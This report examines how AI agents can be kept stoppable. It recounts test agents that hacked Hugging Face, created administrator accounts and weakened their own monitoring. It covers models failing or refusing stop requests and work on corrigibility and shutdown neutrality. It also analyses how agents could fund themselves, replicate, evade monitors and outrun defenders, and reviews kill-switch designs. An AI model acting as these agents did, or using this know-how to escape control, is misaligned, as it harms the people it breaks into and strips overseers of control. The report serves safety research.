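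Hugging Face first tried to use hosted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. Lawful users can therefore have good reasons to depend less on providers, but doing so also makes their agents harder for a provider to stop.

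### How long it took to halt the agents

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven days after they regained internet access. Responders began ending the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines that hosted OpenAI's software service and created an administrator account. Some of them used a different unreleased model and got in with access material that earlier agents left behind. Switching off the first group on 13 July would not by itself have removed that material.

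The day after the test was ended, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test from starting again. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. OpenAI owned both the model and the computers, and it still needed ten days from the alert to find every running version.

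OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing activity, adopted after the incident, applies to the most severe alerts, which summon staff at any hour. The alerts come from monitors that read the reasoning that models write out as they work. In June, the on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing and let them continue. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false.

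The rule would also have been fast enough in July, provided the monitors raised the alarm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a pause might take an hour in total. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have stopped the agents before they read the 956 secrets.

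OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied that incident and used what it learned to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, and the next incident may look different. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, it missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

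The new system still relies on a person to answer the alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert within a short time, although an agent that triggered no alert would keep running. The company eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut agents down without human involvement.

### How these cases came to light

Everything known about these systems comes from cases that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Malware that runs a local model and avoids detection does not appear in Google's reports, and a company has little reason to announce that it stopped its own agent before harm occurred. The published cases therefore cannot show how often shutdown points work.

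The companies involved also influence what outsiders can examine. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face incident. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May, the decision in June not to stop the test, and the shutdown on 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those events.

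METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

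## Theory: when an agent can be stopped and when it would accept it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on OpenAI for their model and computers. An agent that could replace whatever its suppliers withdrew would be harder to stop. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence an agent might reach, based on what it can do. Whether an agent would give up a dependency once it could is a separate question, which researchers were studying long before agents could do much by themselves.

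### Four levels of self-sufficiency

At the first level, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computers and money. Most of today's agents are at this level. Each later level removes something that could have stopped the agent at the previous level.

| Level | What the agent has gained | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsor-funded | Tools, and the ability to carry out long tasks | The sponsor, by ending the process or revoking credentials |
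| 2. Self-funded | Money it controls, and enough income to cover its costs | The company that hosts it, or a service whose account it needs |
| 3. Replicating | The ability to rent new machines and restart itself there | Defenders who remove copies faster than new ones appear, or whoever controls something that all the copies share |
| 4. Adapting | The ability to change its own code and methods when conditions change | Probably only several suppliers acting together |

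Qu and colleagues call an agent at the fourth level "self-sovereign". By their definition, no single party could easily shut it down, but several parties together might. In April 2026 they knew of no agent that had reached this level. They expect one soon because the separate parts already exist, but they also list unsolved problems, such as small errors that build up over long tasks and agents that can break things that used to work when they change their own methods.

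An agent doesn't have to go through the levels in order. For example, Guan and colleagues tested a worm that broke into machines instead of renting them, so it spread without earning anything.

### Paying its own way

An agent becomes self-funded when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating costs.

Qu and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company MiniMax, which reports that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week. They also cite the blogging agent that earned about $200 in a week. At MiniMax's price, that agent would have had about $32 left for everything else. The figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent has broken even, but they suggest that a cheap agent with one narrow source of income could come close.

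Breaking even on average does not guarantee survival, because income varies. An agent with $50 in reserve and costs of $24 a day would run out of money on the third day of an account suspension.

Even a rich agent depends on the company that hosts it. If that company deletes the server, the money stays in the wallet, but no program is left to spend it. To survive, the agent would need a copy already running elsewhere.

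### Copies that appear faster than defenders remove them

For replicating agents, Qu and colleagues give a simple condition: the copies persist if new working copies appear faster than defenders remove existing ones.

Suppose an agent has 100 copies, and copies are added and removed at rates proportional to their number. If removals exceed additions by 0.1 per copy per day, the number left after t days is 100 × e^(−0.1t). That is about 37 copies after ten days, and less than one after about 46 days. If additions exceed removals by the same amount, the 100 copies become about 272 in ten days.

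However, defenders rarely remove a fixed share of the copies each day. Suppose a response team can remove ten copies a day and each copy produces 0.05 new copies a day. If the team starts when there are 100 copies, about five new ones appear on the first day, and the team finishes in about two weeks. If it starts at 300, about fifteen appear on the first day, and the total keeps growing. At 200 copies, new ones appear as fast as the team removes them, so the team has to start before then to succeed.

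Chance matters too when there are few copies. Even if copies appear twice as fast as defenders remove them, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because defenders may catch the first few. If it starts with ten, the chance is about one in a thousand. Chance can also help the agent, as it did when staff in the Toronto laboratory missed a single copy and the worm spread again.

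The condition also leaves out shared dependencies. If all the copies rely on a single model or wallet, whoever controls it can stop them all, however fast they multiply. Qu and colleagues describe how developers could profit without keeping this control, by giving each copy its own wallet for running costs and having it pass on only its surplus. Copies that rent their machines face another limit, since 272 copies doing the same work compete for the same customers and each has its own bills to pay.

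### Whether central control can only make such agents rarer

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". They reason that an agent can spread its copies across companies and countries, and that a cryptocurrency wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor.

Their own two conditions allow for a stronger effect. Identity checks on cloud customers would slow the creation of new copies, and faster account closures would speed up removal. Suppliers that refused anonymous customers would push agents towards more expensive ones. If enough suppliers did these things, the agents would run out of money or copies, and none would be left. The claim therefore assumes that some suppliers will always remain outside the controls. This assumption about companies and governments is reasonable given the history of botnets. When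 McColo went offline, for example, the botnets it had hosted moved elsewhere.

The claim is more convincing for self-sovereign agents in general than for any particular one. Defenders kept Conficker's creators from controlling it for years, but other people continued to build botnets. Somebody could likewise release a new agent after defenders stopped the last one. Making such agents rarer would still reduce harm, although Qu and colleagues warn that even a few could have a large effect, as early malware did.

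### When deferring to a human pays

An agent that could remove its tether might still keep it. The usual reason to expect it to remove the tether is that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three colleagues worked out when an agent would still accept being switched off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*).

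In their game, a robot considering a plan can carry it out without letting a human interfere, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is not sure whether the plan is good.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices have these expected values:

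- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is better because the human stops the plan only when it is bad. If the human instead stops a fraction e of good plans and allows the same fraction of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4, the value of going ahead without waiting, only while e is below one third. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

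A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it puts the chance of a good plan at 99 percent, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that is certain the plan is good has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain, though the coin-toss example shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

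In the off-switch game, the robot keeps its switch because it can learn something about its plan from the human's decision. For an agent with external dependencies, it would therefore matter why a supplier withdrew something. The agent would learn nothing about its plan from a power cut, or from a cloud company closing its account over an unpaid bill, so the game gives it no reason to preserve dependencies like these. The game does give it a reason to keep a dependency controlled by someone who follows its work and is good at judging it.

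### Keeping the off switch and passing it on

An agent that is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal may still resist shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

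A "corrigible" agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. It does not deceive them, and it repairs safety measures or at least tells them when one is broken. It also preserves their ability to shut it down as it changes itself or creates new agents. A corrigible agent on a lease would report a faulty permission check and give its copies the same lease.

Soares and colleagues then tried to write a goal that would produce this behaviour for a single shutdown button. The goal had to give the agent reason to:

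- shut down when someone presses the button;
- leave people free to press it;
- avoid pressing it or causing anyone else to;
- create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise get on with its normal task.

It is hard to stop an agent from preventing a shutdown without giving it a reason to cause one. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task. If shutting down earns 3 points, the agent has a reason to block the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 15, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. One solution, called utility indifference, adjusts the score for shutting down so that it always equals what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and it shuts down when someone presses the button.

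However, this agent has no reason to make the things it builds stoppable. Soares and colleagues describe such an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes even slightly more effort, the agent leaves the command out, however much harm the machines could do after a shutdown. The adjustment cancels any loss the agent would otherwise count from that harm.

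The adjustment can also encourage an agent to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can raise this to 10 by building an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the adjustment also gives the agent 10 points after a press.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all five demands. The demand about new agents matters most for an agent that replicates, because switching off the original achieves little if its copies resist shutdown.

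### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will nearly always prefer either to keep running or to stop, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button. The exception is an agent that values the two prospects exactly equally, and any small change in either prospect would give it a preference.

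Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping one of the assumptions. He compares the agent to someone choosing ice cream. They might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. Between two such futures, the agent prefers the one in which it achieves more. If it would run longer in one future than in the other, it has no preference, however good or bad either is. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Together with some other conditions, POST implies that the agent will not give up anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

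*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested AI models on choices of this kind. In one, the model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a summary scoring 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a summary scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that manages its own running, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would write it. A neutral model would not, because its summary would be two points worse whether shutdown came early or late.

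Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or computing power that the agent could have spent on its task. Thornley therefore concludes that a neutral agent would almost never resist, even if its goals were wrong. He notes that an agent could still block shutdown by accident. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips might happen to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This is also a reason to give an agent more than one tether.

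### Objections to the theorem and the remedy

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about dangerous situations. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request gives the agent new information, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares what people want may not want to disobey. Similarly, a dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when its owner asks. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is imminent must also show that they would misunderstand or ignore an urgent warning.

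This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it applies less to the proposal, which Thornley intends as a backstop in case training fails to make agents care about such warnings. Withdrawing a dependency may also involve no request. When a lease lapses or a registry reassigns a domain, the agent may notice only that something has stopped working.

Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a few coins in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect many more. An agent trained to be neutral picks each length about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thornley's paper contains a partial answer. Outside training, an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, and under that uncertainty a neutral agent acts as if it could not affect how long it runs. It does not choose at random, and it can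 still invest resources now for later benefit.

Neutrality can still have serious downsides. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent manages a user's money. Honest work earns $1 now, with a 99 percent chance that the agent stays in operation long enough to earn another $100. Theft earns $2 now but cuts that chance to 1 percent. A neutral agent steals, because theft leaves the user a dollar richer whether the shutdown comes early or late. The user's expected gain falls from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut down such an agent and retrain it to avoid theft, since it will not resist. Retraining helps only if someone notices the problem, and it does not undo the theft.

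### Training agents to be neutral

The training method lowers an agent's reward each time it chooses a running time it has chosen before. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that moved around a small grid (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024).

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported results for more complex agents and for a language model. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the language-model results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and randomised the order. The October update of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four open-weight models and compares the neutrality training with ordinary training on the same questions.

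| Model | Paid to delay shutdown: ordinary training | Paid to delay shutdown: neutrality training | Small benefit: ordinary training | Small benefit: neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The training moved all four models in the intended direction, even though it included no questions with uncertain shutdown times. The models still nearly always influenced the timing when doing so improved their work and required no sacrifice, so the training did not simply make their answers more random. But Thornley's argument applies only to an agent that never makes a sacrifice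 to influence the timing, and on the main test the trained models still did so in about two thirds of answers or more. The tests also used written questions about imaginary shutdowns, so they do not show what the models would do as agents with real tasks.

Neutrality may not extend to new agents either. In a discussion published with the update, Thornley acknowledged that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. If creating subagents improved the agent's results no matter how long it ran, it would create them, and they might resist shutdown. He expects that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources hiding them, so people would probably notice. He also points out that an exact copy of a neutral model is neutral too. That is true of the weights, but a tether may be in the program around the model, where an agent can remove it, as the worm in Toronto removed part of its launch check.

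### How current agents respond to a stop request

Recent tests support Thorstad's view that the wording and source of a request matter. Thorstad cites Google DeepMind researchers who repeated an experiment in which models had resisted shutdown. All three models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that a request came from their operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6 percent of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent of those based on real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

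Agents obeyed stop requests less reliably when they could not check who had sent them. On command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 percent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. There were fewer runs without the check, and they differed in some other details, so the missing check may not explain the whole increase. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed real requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 false ones. Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. A reliable way to identify the operator would therefore make agents more likely to obey real stop requests and ignore false ones.

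In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the refusals and delays came after the agent had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. Some agents put finishing their work ahead of stopping. One treated a warning about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The tests measured whether agents stop when asked, but not whether they would leave a tether in place or pass it on to their copies.

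### Unable to drop a dependency, or unwilling to

An agent may keep a dependency because it has no substitute or because it would keep the dependency even if it had one. Its behaviour can look the same in both cases until a substitute becomes available. For example, OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the July incident, but that does not show that they would have turned down other computers.

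| | Would keep the dependency | Would drop the dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Has no substitute | Withdrawal stops the agent, and the agent does not look for a way round it | Withdrawal stops the agent, unless it finds a substitute |
| Has a substitute | Withdrawal stops the agent for as long as it remains willing | Withdrawal interrupts the agent at most |

Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough agent might get past limits that had looked secure. By that reasoning, an external dependency is safest on an agent that would not try to remove it. But an agent's willingness to be shut down can fail too, and an agent with no substitute for what it needs will still stop when someone withdraws it.

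Whether an agent can be stopped and whether it would accept being stopped also call for different tests. The replication experiments by Air and colleagues measured what agents can do, while stop requests and questions about delaying shutdown measure what agents choose to do. Developers can influence those choices through training. Anthropic, for instance, asks Claude in its constitution not to undermine human oversight. But users of an open-weight model can remove such a disposition with further training.

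An agent's operator can also remove a dependency, whatever the agent would have chosen. For example, the operator could add a second model provider or delete a permission check. Botnet operators removed dependencies from programs that had no preferences. A tether works against such an operator only if it depends on something that neither the agent nor the operator can replace.

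## Designs that keep an agent dependent on outside infrastructure

Whether a tether holds when an agent or its operator tries to get rid of it depends on four conditions:

- The agent cannot do its work without the resource.
- The agent and its operator cannot get the resource elsewhere.
- The check that grants or refuses the resource is out of the agent's reach.
- Copies of the agent need the resource too.

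Suppose a shop's email agent reads a permission file on the shop's computer each morning. The file is a weak shutdown point because the agent could answer email without it and could also edit it. The shop's electricity is a better one because the agent needs it and has no access to the power station, but cutting the shop's power would not stop a copy of the agent running on a computer elsewhere.

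No published design meets all four conditions if the operator is determined to remove the agent's dependency on outside infrastructure. Several work well if the operator wants to keep it, because the agent would then have to find a substitute without the operator's help.

| Design | Status | Agent needs it | No substitute | Out of the agent's reach | Copies need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a provider's servers | Deployed | Yes | Only for tasks that other models cannot do | Yes, while the weights stay there | Yes |
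| Short-lived credentials | Deployed | If the task needs the account | Depends on the service | Yes, if the service checks the expiry date | Yes, unless they have their own |
| Stop products at a model gateway | Deployed | Yes | Not if the agent has another route to a model | Yes | Yes, if they use the gateway |
| Spending limits | Deployed | If the agent has to buy things | Not if it has other money | Yes | Yes, if they share the budget |
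| Launch permit | Run in a laboratory | Only because its code asks for one | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Licensed chips | Proposed, though some parts exist | Yes | Not while unlicensed chips are available | Intended to be | Yes, on licensed chips |

### Models kept on a provider's servers

AI companies keep their best models on their own servers mainly for commercial reasons, but doing so is also the most common way to keep an agent dependent on outside infrastructure. The agent needs its model at every step, it cannot access the provider's account system, and its copies have to send their requests to the same servers.

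Cutting off access to a hosted model no longer stops an agent once a freely available model can do the agent's task. An agent that looks for flaws in software may need one of the best models, while an agent that sorts invoices can probably switch to an open-weight one.

It also stops working if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model where the provider has no account to close. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states.

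In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed that companies limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, so that the weights take longer to steal. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second could send out a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the company allowed only five gigabytes a day beyond its normal traffic, the same theft would take 200 days, giving staff much longer to notice it. The limit protects small models less, since a 60-gigabyte model could be stolen in 12 days.

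Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind. They work only if they cover every route out of the building, including easily overlooked ones. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got out through the service that supplied them with software.

### How long a lease lets an agent run

A lease limits how long an agent can run after someone decides to stop it. If staff refuse to renew a ten-minute lease, the agent runs for at most ten more minutes, but with a 24-hour lease it may run for another day. The break-in at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours, so a 24-hour lease could have expired too late even if someone had refused to renew it as soon as the break-in began.

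Short leases make an agent less reliable. A renewal service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. An agent that fails closed may lose some or all of that time, depending on how long each outage lasts and how early the agent renews.

| | Ten-minute lease, renewed every five minutes | 24-hour lease, renewed every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running time after staff refuse to renew | 5 to 10 minutes | 23 to 24 hours |
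| Time lost to a single outage of 8.8 hours | About 8.6 hours | None |
| Time lost to 105 separate outages of five minutes | None | None |

A long lease keeps a brief outage at the renewal service from interrupting the agent's work, but it makes stopping the agent very slow. An operator can shorten the wait by also sending a stop command, and rely on the lease expiring only if the command fails.

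Much also depends on how the service decides whether to renew a lease. If it renews every lease automatically, the agent stops when it loses contact with the service, but nobody has considered whether it should keep running.

Businesses already use something close to a lease when they give an agent a token, a digital pass that opens an account for a limited time. Okta, a company that manages logins, calls its way of disabling an agent a kill switch. An administrator has to switch off the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. An administrator who forgets to revoke them may think the agent has stopped when it can still use the account.

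The software company Elastic handles the same problem differently. According to its *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, revoked tokens stop working the next time the system validates them. This is faster if validation happens often, but a service that validates tokens through a central server needs a rule for when that server doesn't respond.

### Why web browsers gave up asking

A secure website has a certificate, a digital document showing that the site's encryption key belongs to it. If a thief steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. Web browsers used to ask the authority whether a certificate was still good before trusting the site. For years, most browsers failed open, meaning that they trusted the site if the authority didn't answer.

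The certificate authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down, and some networks blocked browsers' revocation checks. Users would have blamed the browser for refusing to open a page, so most browsers accepted a certificate when they got no reply. But a criminal who can impersonate a website often controls the victim's connection and can block the check too. In 2012, the Google engineer Adam Langley compared the checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making them by default and relied instead on a list of important revocations that Google distributed.

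In a stricter version, a website could get a certificate with an instruction for browsers to reject it unless it came with recent proof that it was still valid. Few sites chose this, since a fault at the certificate authority could have taken them offline.

The industry has moved towards certificates that expire sooner. Until March 2026 a certificate could last 398 days. The limit is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, offers certificates that last about six days, and in August 2025 it shut down the service that let browsers check whether a certificate had been revoked. A browser can read an expiry date without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't prevent the check by blocking a connection.

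Unlike a browser, which gains nothing from trusting an expired certificate, an AI agent or the person running it may gain a lot from ignoring an expired lease. The party that supplies the resource should therefore check the expiry date. If a cloud company refuses expired tokens, the agent loses access even if its own code ignores the date.

### A launch permit that researchers built and ran

Guan and colleagues designed their laboratory worm so that a copy could start only after getting a permit from a service on the host computers, outside the virtual machines. The worm's software first checked that it was on a virtual machine with an expected network address. The service then refused any request from outside the test network. Because another network might use the same addresses, the service also exchanged a cryptographic challenge with the software.

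A separate program kept checking the barriers around the experiment, and if one failed, the service stopped issuing permits until someone restored it. A copy that couldn't get a permit shut down immediately. Agents sometimes removed the part of the check that was stored in their own files, but the containment outside their reach held.

The service did well on the fourth condition, since every copy faced the check. It did badly on the first, because the worm could do all its work without a permit and needed one only because its code included the check. An agent depends more heavily on a hosted model, which does part of its work and can't be replaced by deleting a few lines of code. The worm also needed a permit only to launch, so a copy that was already running didn't have to renew it.

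The researchers accepted these limits. They built the service to guard against accidents, such as a colleague starting the worm on an ordinary laptop, and they point out that a malicious person could delete the check from the source code. Their use of the service is good evidence that a launch check can run alongside an agent for weeks of experiments, but it provides no evidence that such a check would restrain someone who had stolen the worm.

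### Stop products for businesses

Companies can now buy controls that sit between their agents and the models those agents use. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one such product, Agent Kill Switch. The agents reach their models through gateways called model proxies, and the product makes a proxy refuse requests from one agent's identity. This is narrower than Axios's description of the product as blocking the credentials an agent needs.

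An accompanying product monitors the traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaks of personal data or attempts to gain extra privileges. A member of staff then reviews the record and decides whether to block the agent, because the product does not block agents automatically. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert for the same agent and problem, so an alert that staff overlook can delay the response by an hour.

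MuleSoft claims in its marketing that a block applies to every model proxy at once, that neighbouring agents will refuse the blocked agent's requests, and that other routes and automatic retries become useless. It doesn't mention there that, according to its documentation, customers have to apply the policy separately to each proxy they want to protect, and the feature works only on gateways they manage themselves. An agent that could reach a model without going through a protected proxy would keep running.

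MuleSoft's better argument is that staff will hesitate less to stop an agent on a suspicion if they can restore it in seconds, because they risk little by blocking it. Such a pause might have made it easier for OpenAI's staff to stop their test in June 2026. However, MuleSoft offers no figures on how customers behave.

The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. In the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the company says a defender can end an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that only one control was available at launch, and it blocks an agent's route to its models through a gateway. CrowdStrike was still developing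 the controls for computers, cloud systems, identities and browsers, and gave no date for the one that ends an agent on the machine. In the summary of its blog post, CrowdStrike (2026), the company promises quick control over access to models and a "foundation" for wider containment, which is closer to the EconoTimes account than to the press release.

CrowdStrike also leaves the decision to a person. Its chief product officer told reporters that staff can stop one agent with "surgical precision" or shut down all of a company's AI (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). Slashdot quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said the product's value will depend on how fast a company notices a problem, which systems the product covers, and whether an intruder has got into the security system itself.

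Both products put the check outside the agent, which is an advantage over a stop command that the model has to read and interpret. They work only if the company knows about the agent and has routed it through the gateway, so they suit a business whose own agent has gone wrong. An employee who runs an unapproved agent with a local model bypasses the gateway, even without meaning to.

### Identity and spending limits

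A company can stop one agent among hundreds only if it can tell them apart. MuleSoft asks customers to register each agent under a unique name, and its proxies compare that name character by character with the one on the block list. MuleSoft says its gateway also tracks which agent is acting, and for whom, as agents pass work to one another.

Delegation makes shutdown difficult, because agents that took over part of a task may keep running after the first one stops. A draft specification from April 2026 (AEGIS, 2026) therefore describes how to revoke delegations as well as credentials and open sessions. According to the draft, people read their email and log in again when asked, while an agent works at machine speed and may be halfway through a long task. The specification is still only a proposal.

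Whether a tether covers copies also depends on how identities are assigned. One order stops all the copies that share the original's identity. If each copy has its own identity, staff can stop a single faulty one, but they need a record of which identities belong together to stop the rest.

Spending limits are simpler, and companies already use them. The work-management company Notion lets its customers run agents, and its *Update agent status* lists reasons an agent may be paused, including reaching a credit limit, runaway use of credits, too many failures and a lack of editors. The last of these would halt an agent that nobody was left to look after. According to EconoTimes, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets customers' agents in the United States pay for market data from the customer's balance, up to a cap.

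An allowance works like a lease in that it runs out unless the owner renews it. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run. If its owner pays $24 each morning, the agent can run for at most a day after the last payment. If the owner pays $720 at the start of the month, it can run for 30 days. Smaller payments give the owner much tighter control, but that control fails as soon as the agent has other income. The cryptocurrency wallets that Qu and colleagues describe would make that possible, as would a customer who paid the agent directly. Spending limits work best against faults, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and they work without anyone having to recognise the fault first.

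### Chips that need a licence

A chip licence would apply the lease to the chips that every agent needs to run. In the Center for a New American Security's 2024 proposal, the manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew each advanced chip's licence. A chip with a lapsed licence would stop working or slow down, regardless of who owned it or what program it was running.

Two later designs would let a chip enforce this. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) proposed a change to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie thought that some existing chips could support licensing within a year, and that Nvidia's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. Someone with the chip in a laboratory could still attack the hardware directly, but Petrie expected such attacks to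 be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making the physical attack harder by building thousands of small, independent security blocks into each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block generates a random number and lets the chip work only after verifying the licensor's digital signature on a licence for that number. Nobody else can issue a valid licence, and an old one won't work because the next random number will be different. WannaCry, by comparison, accepted any answer from anyone. The paper presents only a design, and nobody can say how well the blocks would resist attack until someone has built them and experts have tried to break them.

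Licensed chips would do better than any other design on the first and third conditions, but the second is a problem because a single large manufacturer outside the scheme would give operators another source of chips. Axios reports that the think tank itself says countries with access to advanced chips "would need to coordinate" so that all such chips contain the mechanism.

The chip also cannot distinguish a dangerous agent from a hospital's scheduling program, so withdrawing the licence stops both. Authorities would therefore need to know which chips an agent was using, and would hesitate to act if it shared them with other users.

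Nvidia, which would have to build the mechanism, opposes it. Its chief security officer wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025 that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the chips' uses. A false alarm or a stolen signing key could therefore endanger people who have nothing to do with AI agents. This is a strong objection to a switch in every chip, but it is weaker here because the think tank had in mind a licence that covers only the most powerful data-centre chips.

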